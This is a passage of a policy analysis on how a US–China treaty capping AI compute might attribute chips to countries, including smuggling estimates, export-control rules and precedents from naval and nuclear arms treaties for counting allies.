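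Neither dataset credits rented compute to the renter. The 10,000 chips would appear as Malaysian in the location data and as the cloud company's in the ownership data, so the Chinese firm's rental would not change China's share in either.

### How much smuggled chips change the ratio

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents has a wide 90% confidence interval, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

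The researchers based this figure on two estimates. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and investigative reports allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. The researchers adjusted this number for false or overstated allegations and for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate starts with the grey market inside China. Multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles gave about 700,000.

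The rough agreement between them is somewhat reassuring, but much depends on guesswork about undetected smuggling. The researchers assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips appear in the public record, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two other estimates, from CNAS and ChinaTalk, are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. They add only limited support, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

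The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's compute at the time. Adding it to the 5% in the ownership data brings China to about 8% and lowers the ratio from 14:1 to about 9:1. The low estimate gives about 11:1 and the high one about 6:1. These figures assume that the smuggled chips had not been credited to the five American giants, which seems safe because the known cases involve server makers and smaller cloud firms. Uncertainty about smuggling alone can therefore change the ratio about as much as the apparent difference between the two datasets.

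### The same chips under four rules

Applying different rules to the same chips isolates the effect of the rule. This example uses 100 units of compute, with 72 in the United States, 10 in China and 18 elsewhere. That split comes from the location data, but the ownership and use figures are invented. American companies own and use all the chips in the United States, and Chinese companies own and use all the chips in China. Of the 18 units elsewhere, American companies directly own 10 and rent 4 of those to Chinese firms. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies own and use 2, and companies from other countries own and use the remaining 6.

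| Attribution rule | United States | China | Others | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72 | 10 | 18 | 7.2 |
| Direct owner | 82 | 10 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Ultimate parent | 82 | 12 | 6 | 6.8 |
| User | 78 | 16 | 6 | 4.9 |

The American lead ranges from 4.9 to 8.2 depending on the rule used to assign chips to countries, even though the chips' locations are the same in every case. China's count is 60% higher under the user rule than under the location rule.

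Once a cap is in force, each side will want a low count for itself and a high one for its rival. China would probably favour direct ownership, since that rule counts American companies' data centres abroad against the United States but doesn't count China's rentals or its foreign subsidiaries' chips against China. Washington's ideal is to count American companies' chips by location and Chinese companies' chips by use. It could defend either rule on its own, but Chinese negotiators would surely notice that it was applying a different rule to each country.

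### Two American rules

Of the rules governments have already written, export controls are the closest to attribution rules. They govern who may receive a chip, not how to add up a national total, but governments had to answer many of the same questions to write them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, is a parent rule. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese. The guidance does not cover the American-owned chips in the running example, because the Chinese firm only rents them.

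Tom's Hardware said the guidance closed a loophole, but the bureau maintained that the requirement had applied since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied because officials had moved it into a larger rule in January 2025, then announced in May that they would not enforce that rule's new parts. The guidance also lets genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already have until further notice. A treaty would likewise have to decide whether companies could keep using chips they bought before it took effect. If it let them, it would still have to specify which country's total those chips count toward.

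Parent and location can conflict even within one country's policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to customers in China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It kept that presumption for firms outside China with Chinese parents. On paper, at least, a Chinese company then had a better chance of getting those chips for a site in China than for one in Malaysia.

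The larger rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration published in its last week. It sorted the world into three groups, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* calls tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 favoured partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Tier 2 was everywhere else, including Malaysia.

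Companies from Tier 1 could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres around the world, outside Tier 3. In return they had to accept limits on where they put their compute:

- no more than 25% of it outside Tier 1;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

The total included the compute of the company's parents and subsidiaries. The framework therefore used the corporate group to decide whose chips they were, and location to decide how many could go in each country. An American group with 1 million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia, and the 10,000 chips in the example would have used a seventh of that limit.

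Percentages of this kind would not work as a cap, because a company that doubles its total compute also doubles what it may build in each country. A treaty that borrowed the idea would also have to set a fixed limit on the number of chips.

Each Tier 2 country also had an allocation for 2025 through 2027 of a total of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of chip speed. Perkins Coie equates this with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its allocation by giving Washington satisfactory security assurances.

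The allocation was much weaker than a national cap, because chips covered by a separate company authorisation did not count toward it. Companies from outside Tier 1 could apply for this authorisation, which gave each of them its own allowance in each country. The allowance rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 chips to 320,000 at Perkins Coie's rate. Several such companies could operate in the same country. At the 2027 allowance, two of them could have brought a country with a nominal limit of 50,000 chips to about 690,000.

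Almost none of this is law any more. Companies were due to start complying in May 2025, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally rescinded most of the framework on November 19, 2026. The surviving parts include an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls on advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The framework is still useful as a detailed draft, though nobody learned how companies would have responded to its limits.

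### Choosing a rule, or a combination

A workable rule has to put every chip on exactly one list. If Washington counts American chips by ownership and Beijing agrees to count Chinese chips by use, the invented example gives 82 units to the United States, 16 to China and 6 to others. The total is 104 units out of 100, because the 4 rented units appear on both the American and Chinese lists. The quickest check on any proposal is to compare the sum of all the lists with the world's stock.

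Applying the tests in a fixed order avoids the problem:

1. A chip in the United States or China counts for that country, whoever owns it.
2. A chip anywhere else counts for the United States or China if its owner's ultimate parent is there.
3. All remaining chips belong to third states. Whether to add an ally's chips to a bloc is a separate decision.

Location comes first because it is the easiest fact to check and because a government can take over chips on its own soil in a crisis. The parent test then covers companies that build abroad to escape the limit. In the example, this assigns 82 units to the United States and 12 to China. Joint ventures outside the two countries would need the proportional split, which will probably be hardest to apply to the large Gulf campuses with several foreign partners.

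This order leaves the Chinese firm's 10,000 rented chips on the American list. Negotiators could move rented chips to the renter's list, but then both national totals would depend on customer records that change by the hour, and every mistake would make both totals wrong. A separate ceiling on rentals seems better. China might be limited to 12 units on its own list and 4 units rented from companies outside China. A mistake in the rental records would then affect only the rental count. A similar ceiling should apply to American companies that rent from third-state owners, since those chips are on neither power's list.

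The drawback is that China can use 16 units while its official count is 12. American negotiators could ask for a lower main limit in exchange, or insist that rented chips count against both sides' limits. Counting them against both would discourage renting, but it deliberately restores the double count, so the parties should keep it out of any ratio they publish.

Putting location first also makes smuggled chips easier to classify, because a chip that inspectors find in China counts as China's even if its papers name an owner in Singapore. But inspectors have to find the chips, and owners in China may not want to declare chips that American prosecutors are looking for, even though selling them is not a crime under Chinese law. The parties would probably have to agree that nobody will use the first declaration as evidence in smuggling cases or as grounds for confiscating the chips. Otherwise,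 China's opening count could be too low by up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

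## How earlier arms treaties counted allies and outsiders

After an attribution rule assigns some chips to third states, the treaty must still settle whether any of those states count as part of a bloc. Arms negotiators have argued over the same question for a century, in talks on battleships, missile submarines and tanks. They found several workable answers, but few lasted longer than the political conditions that produced them.

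### One quota for an empire

In 1921 the United States called a conference in Washington to stop a race to build *capital ships*, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies of the time relied on to win wars. One of the powers it invited, the British Empire, had several governments. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were dominions, which governed themselves at home but were not fully independent, and Australia's navy had its own battlecruiser.

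The conference gave the British Empire a single quota, which the treaty did not divide between Britain and the dominions. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each in the long run, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

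The dominions of Australia and Canada signed and ratified separately, as did India, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922). But the dominions had no votes of their own. In a report now in the National Library of New Zealand, Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, wrote that every final decision was that of the Empire "as an indivisible unity", and that Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, answered yes or no for everyone.

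Australia lost its flagship because the treaty counted its ships with Britain's. The treaty listed ships for scrapping by age, regardless of which government had paid for them. George Pearce, Australia's delegate, told the Senate that HMAS Australia had to be scrapped because the British Navy had more newer ships than the quota allowed (Historic Hansard's *27 July 1922* (1922)). The Australian navy sank her off Sydney on 12 April 1924.

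Semaphore's *A Loss More Symbolic Than Material?* (2004), an Australian Navy paper, makes a good case that Australia could have refused to give up the battlecruiser. The Australian government paid for the ship and controlled her, and Britain could not put her in its quota without that government's consent. Australia agreed largely to save money, as its war loans came to 68% of GDP and keeping the ship in service took the largest share of the navy's budget. The single quota succeeded with an ally that was fairly glad to be rid of the weapon, so it doesn't prove that a great power can bargain away an unwilling ally's weapons.

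Britain also had a formal alliance with Japan, dating from 1902. By the treaty's figures, the two together would have had 840,000 tons against America's 525,000. American officials feared that the alliance might draw Britain into a war between Japan and the United States, according to Semaphore's *The Washington Naval Conference and Australia's Regional Security*. The conference counted the British and Japanese fleets separately, and the two countries replaced their alliance with a vaguer treaty that included the United States and France. The four powers promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to confer in a crisis, but not to defend one another.

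Ending an alliance is the cleanest way to solve the problem of counting allies, but it can have serious drawbacks. Australia's prime minister, William Hughes, told his parliament that the new treaties did not guarantee material support in the event of an attack. The equal tonnage also did not give the navies equal strength in the Pacific, because Britain had to spread its ships over a worldwide empire while Japan could keep its fleet there.

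The drafters dealt with countries outside the treaty mainly by restricting the parties' shipyards. A party that built a warship for an outsider had to keep it within the treaty's size limits and tell the other parties about the contract. It could not give or sell its existing warships to any foreign navy. If it went to war, it could not seize ships that its yards were building for someone else, since those ships could otherwise have served as a reserve fleet. These early non-circumvention clauses could work because the five powers had most of the world's naval strength and shipyards.

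### The escalator clause

The Washington Treaty offered only a weak remedy if an outsider began building warships on a large scale. A party that felt less secure could ask for a conference, but any amendment needed the agreement of all parties.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) and added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The new limits bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, because France and Italy would not accept them. Britain had more reason than the United States or Japan to worry about the French and Italian fleets, so it wanted a way out of the limits if France and Italy kept building.

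Article 21, the original escalator clause, let a party exceed its limits if it believed that new construction by a country not bound by them materially affected its own security (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). The party had to state the size of the increase and give reasons, but it did not need anyone's consent. The other parties could then make a proportionate increase in the same types of ship.

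Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The destroyer limits were 150,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 105,500 for Japan. The British increase entitled the other two to raise their limits in proportion, by 40,000 tons for the United States and about 28,000 for Japan. In total, the three parties were allowed about 108,000 more tons under a clause meant to address building by outsiders.

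Japan had by then walked out of talks on a replacement. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without it in March 1936 (NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit returned to 16 inches when Japan did not accept the smaller size by April 1937. The parties could also depart from their declared building programmes three months after one of them gave notice (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand).

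As Navy General Board, a naval history site, points out, no clause raised the tonnage limit automatically, so raising it took more diplomacy. In February 1938 Japan refused to disclose what it was building. The three parties invoked their escalator clause at the end of March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The clause did what its drafters wanted, because nobody had to choose between breaking the treaty and falling behind. But the governments using it had to guess what they needed to match, and they guessed much too low. Japan was building the Yamato class, at more than 60,000 tons each.

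### A percentage of somebody else's fleet

The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a very small navy. In 1935 Hitler offered Britain a ratio instead of a fixed number, and Britain accepted that the German fleet should be 35% of the combined naval strength of the members of the Commonwealth (NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*).

Counting the dominions' ships as British now favoured Germany. In 1922 an Australian warship had used up part of the British quota, but under the 1935 agreement a new 10,000-ton Australian cruiser would have entitled Germany to build another 3,500 tons. A government whose limit is tied to its rival's total has reason to want that total to include as much as possible.

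*BRITAIN AND GERMANY*, a July 1935 press report in Papers Past, put British tonnage at around 1.2 million, which would have allowed Germany about 400,000 tons. The ratio for submarines was higher, at 45%, and Germany could claim parity if it thought circumstances required it. The report called the deal a good bargain for Britain. It looked worse for France, which had about 600,000 tons, because it allowed Germany a fleet about two-thirds the size of the French one and Britain had settled this without France.

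The German ratio stayed the same even if a third country's navy grew. If other countries built warships on an exceptional scale, Germany could only ask Britain to review the situation. This made the fixed ratio much simpler than an escalator clause, since the two governments had to watch only each other.

A pegged percentage limits a ratio but not the total. As Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, Germany's allowance rose too. Germany ended the agreement in April 1939, saying that it had made the offer in the belief that the two countries would never fight again (WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1939)). The British reply reviewed the 1935 notes to show when they had allowed for changes (WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*). Germany's surface fleet was still well short of 35% then, so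 the agreement provides almost no evidence of how well a peg would restrain a country that was trying to exceed it.

### SALT I and the allied submarines

Allies complicated the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union almost from the start. The United States had promised to defend countries across an ocean, while the Soviet Union's allies were nearby. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* lists this difference among the reasons the two sides struggled to define an equal balance.

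The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze missile launchers for five years, but its submarine limits were unequal. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States could go from 656 submarine-based launchers to 710, on 44 boats, while the Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950, on up to 62 boats. Both had to retire older launchers to make room for the new ones. Any modern missile counted toward the limit, whatever type of submarine carried it (Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* (1972)).

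The two governments explained the gap differently. The Soviet side presented it as partial compensation for the submarines of America's NATO allies and for American submarine bases in Europe. In a unilateral statement, it said that the United States and its allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. Subtracting the 41 American boats and their 656 launchers leaves nine British and French boats with 144 launchers. The Soviet side claimed the right to a corresponding increase if the allies went beyond that.

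The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. American officials defended the numbers by pointing to production rates. The United States had no submarines under way that could be ready before about 1978, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern boats within five years, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes. By this account, the unequal limits kept the Soviet fleet well below the size it would otherwise have reached, and the justification did not involve allied forces.

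The numbers fit the American account somewhat better. Adding 144 allied launchers to the American ceiling gives 854, about 100 fewer than the Soviet Union's 950, so allied submarines can explain only part of the Soviet advantage. But the two governments could sign the same limits without agreeing on the reasons for them. Soviet leaders could tell their generals that they had won compensation for the British and French submarines, while the American government could tell Britain and France that it had conceded nothing on their behalf.

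This kind of ambiguity helps get a treaty signed but can cause disputes later. If France had built more boats than the Soviet statement allowed for, Moscow would have claimed a right that Washington said did not exist. The US Senate also objected to the unequal limits and asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two leaders agreed on equal totals, and the Soviet side dropped its demand for compensation.

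In the SALT II treaty of 1979, each party instead promised not to circumvent the limits "through any other state or states". The Soviet Union had wanted a ban on transferring weapons and technology to allies, which would have threatened Britain's purchases of American missiles. The United States told its NATO allies that the vaguer promise would not affect existing cooperation, and soon afterwards it agreed to sell Britain the Trident missile. SALT II never formally entered into force, so nobody had to decide whether the sale circumvented the limits.

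### British and French missiles in the 1980s

The question of how to count allies came up again in the talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which opened in 1981. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO planned to install American missiles in response unless a deal made them unnecessary. President Reagan proposed that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles.

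In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe to 162, the number he attributed to Britain and France (64 British and 98 French). The United States would have deployed none of its planned missiles. The offer was a clear example of compensation because it set the Soviet limit equal to the arsenals of two countries that were not taking part in the negotiations.

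Britain, France and the United States all rejected the offer. Britain and France said their missiles were a last resort for their own survival, and the United States said it had no authority to bargain over those missiles. West Germany had the most to lose, since it would have faced 162 Soviet missiles with no American ones to counter them, and could not be sure that Britain or France would fire in its defense. The two sides would also have had equal numbers of missiles but not of warheads. The 162 SS-20s could have hit 486 separate targets, while most of the British and French missiles could hit only one each.

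The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand that British and French forces be counted. The treaty he and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and didn't mention British or French forces.

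The Soviet demand to count allied missiles had probably become negotiable in part because both sides moved to zero. When the Soviet Union wanted to keep some SS-20s, it used the allied missiles to justify having more than the United States. With both sides at zero, it had no surplus to justify. It also still had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach Britain and France, so it lost little by leaving their missiles out. France kept 18 land-based missiles in the banned range until 1996, which caused the treaty no difficulty.

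West Germany's 72 Pershing 1A missiles did delay the talks. The United States owned their nuclear warheads, and Moscow wanted the missiles gone, but Washington would not put an ally's missiles in a bilateral treaty. Chancellor Helmut Kohl solved the problem in August 1987 by promising to scrap them once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated their own. A willing ally can thus make a separate pledge about weapons the treaty does not cover.

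The treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained about China, which had never been a party. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. France's 18 missiles had troubled nobody, but their number had stayed constant while China's force grew for 30 years.

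### When members of a bloc change sides

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in November 1990, is the closest thing in arms control to full bloc accounting. It divided its parties into two groups, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and gave each group the same limits between the Atlantic and the Urals, including 20,000 tanks. NATO had wanted equal limits because the eastern side had many more tanks, so the Soviets would have to make far deeper cuts.

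A group limit alone would have let the Soviet Union keep nearly all of its side's tanks and leave its allies with hardly any. The treaty therefore limited each state to 13,300 tanks, about two thirds of a group's total. Each group divided its allowance among its members. The Soviet Union took 13,150 tanks and its five allies shared the remaining 6,850. A member could increase its share only if another member of its group accepted a smaller one.

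The drafters defined the groups by the alliance a country had belonged to. The eastern alliance dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty was in force, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In 1992, eight of its successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves, and Russia got 6,400 tanks. The method succeeded here because the successor states could split the Soviet quota without reopening the limits for everyone else.

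Allies that changed sides were harder to handle. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 but legally stayed in the eastern group, with a combined allowance of 3,522 tanks. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. By then NATO members held the allies' entire share of 6,850 tanks. Counted by actual alliance, the equal limits of 20,000 had become 26,850 for NATO and 13,150 for the rest of the eastern group, and Russia's own allowance was less than half of the smaller figure. Most countries had far fewer tanks than their allowance, so the military change was much smaller than the one on paper, but it was still hard for a Russian official to call the result parity.

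When a country changes sides, its quota moves from one bloc's total to the other's, so the difference between the blocs shifts by twice that quota. Poland had an allowance of 1,730 tanks, so its switch moved the balance by 3,460.

To fix the problem, the parties agreed in 1999 on an adapted treaty that replaced the group limits with limits for each country and each territory. It never came into force because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Meanwhile the three Baltic states joined NATO without having been parties to the original treaty, so no limit applied to forces on their soil. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO members then suspended their own participation.

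The counting rules were only partly to blame for this. Russia had troops where its neighbours did not want them, and by 2023 it was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine. But the old groups gave Moscow a grievance it could easily put into numbers, and the repair depended on good relations that NATO enlargement was already straining.

### Who counts after New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and did not count any other country's. Russia had proposed keeping the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China (Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)).

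President Trump pressed for three-way talks again during Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, and Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks between Russia and the United States were long overdue (The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026)). In October Peskov added that such talks would have to take the British and French arsenals into account (RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026)).

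Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and announced no arms control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

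On 5 December the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, doubted that going back to the old nuclear agreements with the United States would be useful. He said that Russia respected China's position and had no military alliance with it, whereas the United States had one with Britain and France, so Russia could not ignore British and French weapons (Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026)). He also mentioned French plans to involve other European countries in nuclear deterrence.

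Lavrov's test, whether a formal alliance exists, is simple to apply and happens to add warheads only to the American side. Washington wants China to accept limits as a power in its own right, so it does not need to show that China would fight for Russia. Arguing about which test is correct will not settle much, since each government has picked the one that counts the other's friends or rivals but not its own.

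Moscow's demand to include Britain and France has probably been a bargaining position that it abandoned when it wanted a deal. Gorbachev signed the 1987 treaty without getting them included, and Russia did the same with New START in 2010. But an ally's unchanged arsenal matters more as two rivals cut their own forces. In 1972, the 144 allied submarine launchers were equal to about 8% of America's long-range missile launchers. Britain and France now have roughly 500 warheads, equal to about a third of the New START limit. The two percentages measure different things, and the second includes warheads that are not deployed, but the increase is clear enough.

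### What happens when an ally builds

A small example makes the techniques easier to compare. Two powers have 100 weapons each, and one of them has an ally with 20. The ally then builds 10 more.

| Technique | Permitted response | Power and its ally | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single quota or group ceiling of 120 | The power or its ally must scrap 10 | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| Pegged percentage (rival may have five sixths of the bloc's total) | Rival may add about 8 | 130 | 108 | 1.20 |
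| Compensation, one for one | Rival may add 10 | 130 | 110 | 1.18 |
| Escalator, as in Article 21 | Rival may add 10, and so may the other power | 140 | 110 | 1.27 |

Only the single quota and the group ceiling keep the total from growing, and both work only if the major power has some say over its ally or is ready to cut its own forces when the ally will not. The two differ mostly in their politics, since the dominions shared a quota that London managed, while each NATO member had its own entitlement and could refuse to give it up.

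The escalator leaves the rival worst off. The rival adds 10 in response to the ally, and the other power then gets a matching increase, so the bloc ends up further ahead than before the ally started building. Article 21 made sense in 1930 because France and Italy were not allied with any of the three parties it protected. The same clause would disadvantage a country whose rival's ally was building, unless the drafters removed the matching increase in that case.

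Compensation and pegging avoid this, but they let everyone build. They also require agreement on whose forces count toward the total, which the United States refused to discuss in 1972 and 1982.

### Where ships and warheads are poor models for chips

The most obvious difference between warships and AI chips is how quickly a country's stock can change. The Washington Treaty assumed that a capital ship would serve for 20 years, and a government could know about a rival's battleship years before it was ready. The three months' notice in the 1936 treaty was short compared with the time needed to build a warship, but at the recent pace, AI chip sales grow by roughly a quarter in three months. A state outside the treaty could buy enough chips to increase its compute considerably before such a notice period ended.

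Computing power also changes hands more easily than weapons do. HMAS Australia could join the British fleet in wartime only if the Australian government transferred her, a visible step. An allied data centre can switch to an American or Chinese customer without moving a chip. A ban like the 1922 one on transferring warships would cover chip sales but not rentals. It would also have to bind companies, whereas the warships in these treaties belonged to governments. The German Pershings, which combined one country's missiles with another's warheads, are the closest parallel to the usual arrangement in cloud computing.

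A few hundred nuclear warheads that can survive an attack are enough to deter almost anyone, so Britain and France matter to Moscow far more than their share of the world's warheads would suggest. There is no well-established equivalent for chips under a cap on total compute. But allies can pool chips more readily than submarines. Britain's submarines patrol under British orders whatever Washington does, while data centres in several countries could run copies of the same American model.

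Allies also gain more from chips in peacetime than they did from warships or tanks. Australia saved money by sinking its battlecruiser, and many governments in 1990 were happy to have fewer tanks. A data centre brings in revenue and does useful work, so an ally that switched one off would become poorer. Allies would therefore be much less willing to accept a single quota than they were in 1922.

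## Deciding which allies count, and for how much

Suppose a treaty allows the United States 75 units of compute and China 25, a ratio of 3:1. American allies hold another 12 units, China's partners hold 2 and neutral countries hold 4. These outside holdings belong to foreign companies and governments, because the attribution rule already counts American-owned and Chinese-owned data centres abroad toward the United States and China.

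Adding the allies' 12 units to the American total makes the ratio 87 to 25, or about 3.5:1. Adding the partners' 2 units to China's total brings it down to about 3.2:1. These are different ways to describe the same chips, so whether anyone gains or loses depends on how the treaty uses the total.

The drafters could require the allies to fit inside the American quota. The United States would have to cut its own compute to 63 units to make room for their 12. Or the drafters could peg China's limit to a third of the American bloc's total, which would raise it from 25 units to 29. Both rules restore a 3:1 ratio between the American bloc and China, but only the quota requires the United States to cut its compute, so American negotiators who had to concede that allies count would probably prefer the peg. The peg also leaves more compute in the world, 122 units against 106, so a government that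 feared AI itself more than it feared its rival might prefer the quota.

Bloc accounting can also help the United States. If the treaty let it hold three times as much as China and its partners together, its limit would be 3 × 27 = 81. The partners' 2 units would account for 6 of that, since each unit in a country friendly to China would entitle the United States to three. If China's limit were instead tied to the American bloc's total at the same 3:1 ratio, each unit in an American ally would entitle China to a third of a unit, and the allies' 12 units would add 4 to its limit. At least one limit has to be a fixed number, because if each depended on the other, every increase on one side would entitle the other to a further one, without end.

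### A ratio Washington has already written

In January 2026 the US government put a ratio of this kind into its export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wanted to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China had to show that its sales there would not exceed half its sales to American customers for use in the United States. The rule measured sales by total processing power, separately for each chip model, starting from that model's first American sale.

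CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and assumed that 85% went to American customers. On those figures, China could have bought 850,000 H200s, half of the 1.7 million sold to American customers. If the rule had counted all 2 million sales, China could have bought 1 million.

The extra 150,000 chips are half of the 300,000 that went to buyers in other countries. Some of those countries are not American allies, so a base of American and allied sales would give a figure between the two. The 85% is also approximate, because CNAS based it on where AI compute in general was located in early 2025, not on H200 sales.

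Under this rule, as with the peg in the example, counting allies would have raised China's limit. Washington wrote the rule alone and left them out. Exporters also had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, but CNAS points out that they did not have to consider orders from allies, so a Japanese company could have ended up waiting for chips behind a Chinese one.

The 850,000 ceiling was nominal. According to CNAS, American officials could approve sales above it, and Chinese customs authorities had reportedly told their agents not to let any H200s in.

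### Four tests for an ally

A *defence treaty* is the easiest test to apply, because governments publish their treaties. The United States has them with NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and several other countries, while China has one, with North Korea. In the example, this test would probably count all 12 allied units and none of the 2 that China's partners hold. It would therefore suit Beijing for the same reason that Lavrov's similar test for nuclear weapons suits Moscow. But it is a poor measure of compute, because a promise to help in a war is not a promise to lend data centres, and NATO's founding treaty lets each member decide what help to give.

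*Shared export controls* are evidence that a country has taken a side, and Chinese officials have good reason to resent a government that refuses to sell China chips. But a chip that the Netherlands or Japan withholds from China does not become available to the United States as a result. If China's complaint is about the controls, the treaty could relax them and leave the quotas unchanged.

The controls are also less shared than the term suggests. The United States decided to allow H200 sales while asking its partners to coordinate their restrictions. Pablo Chavez of CNAS called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington" in comments quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe.

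*Legal power over the chips* is a more promising test, but it needs careful wording. American export law still applies to advanced chips once they are abroad. The January rule, for instance, kept a presumption that officials would refuse requests to re-export H200s to China from other countries. This gives Washington a veto over where chips go, but not control over how they are used. Washington can use the veto to stop a Japanese company from reselling its chips to a Chinese one, but not to make the company run an American model.

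Negotiators should ask whether the patron can direct the chips to its own use. A contract that gives an American agency priority at an allied data centre would pass this test, but an export licence, which gives only a veto, would not. If a veto were enough, the test would count most advanced chips in neutral countries as American. It would even count H200s in China, because the January rule restricted who could use them remotely and where their owners could send models trained on them.

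Weighting allies by *likely transfer in a crisis* comes closest to what a rival fears. A negotiator estimates how likely the ally is to side with its patron and what share of its compute it would then lend or use to run the patron's models, and multiplies the two to get a weight. Joint training runs and contracts that reserve computing time for the patron would be strong evidence of likely transfer.

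Peacetime research programmes are much weaker evidence. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that in October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative that would, among other things, widen researchers' access to advanced computing. The countries IANS lists with the story include Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance.

Negotiators could reasonably discuss any country that has a defence treaty or a standing compute-sharing agreement with either power, and weight it by how much compute it would likely transfer to that power. Export controls would affect neither decision.

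### Full, partial and zero weights

With a full weight, an ally's chips count as if its patron owned them. China gains from this under either rule in the example, but the allies may lose, because a shared quota gives Washington a reason to press them to build less. A zero weight favors the United States and leaves the allies free to build, but China then bears the whole risk that they will lend the United States their chips in a crisis. A partial weight divides that risk between the two countries.

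| Weight on the allies' 12 units | US–China ratio with allies added | US limit if allies fit inside its quota | China's limit at a third of the bloc's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.48 | 63 | 29 |
| One half | 3.24 | 69 | 27 |
| One quarter | 3.12 | 72 | 26 |
| Zero | 3.00 | 75 | 25 |

Counting allies at full weight instead of zero takes 12 units from the United States under the quota but gives China only 4 more under the peg. The two governments might therefore agree on a high weight with a peg more easily than on a low weight with a quota. For example, a weight of one half with a peg gives China 2 more units, while a weight of one quarter with a quota takes 3 from the United States.

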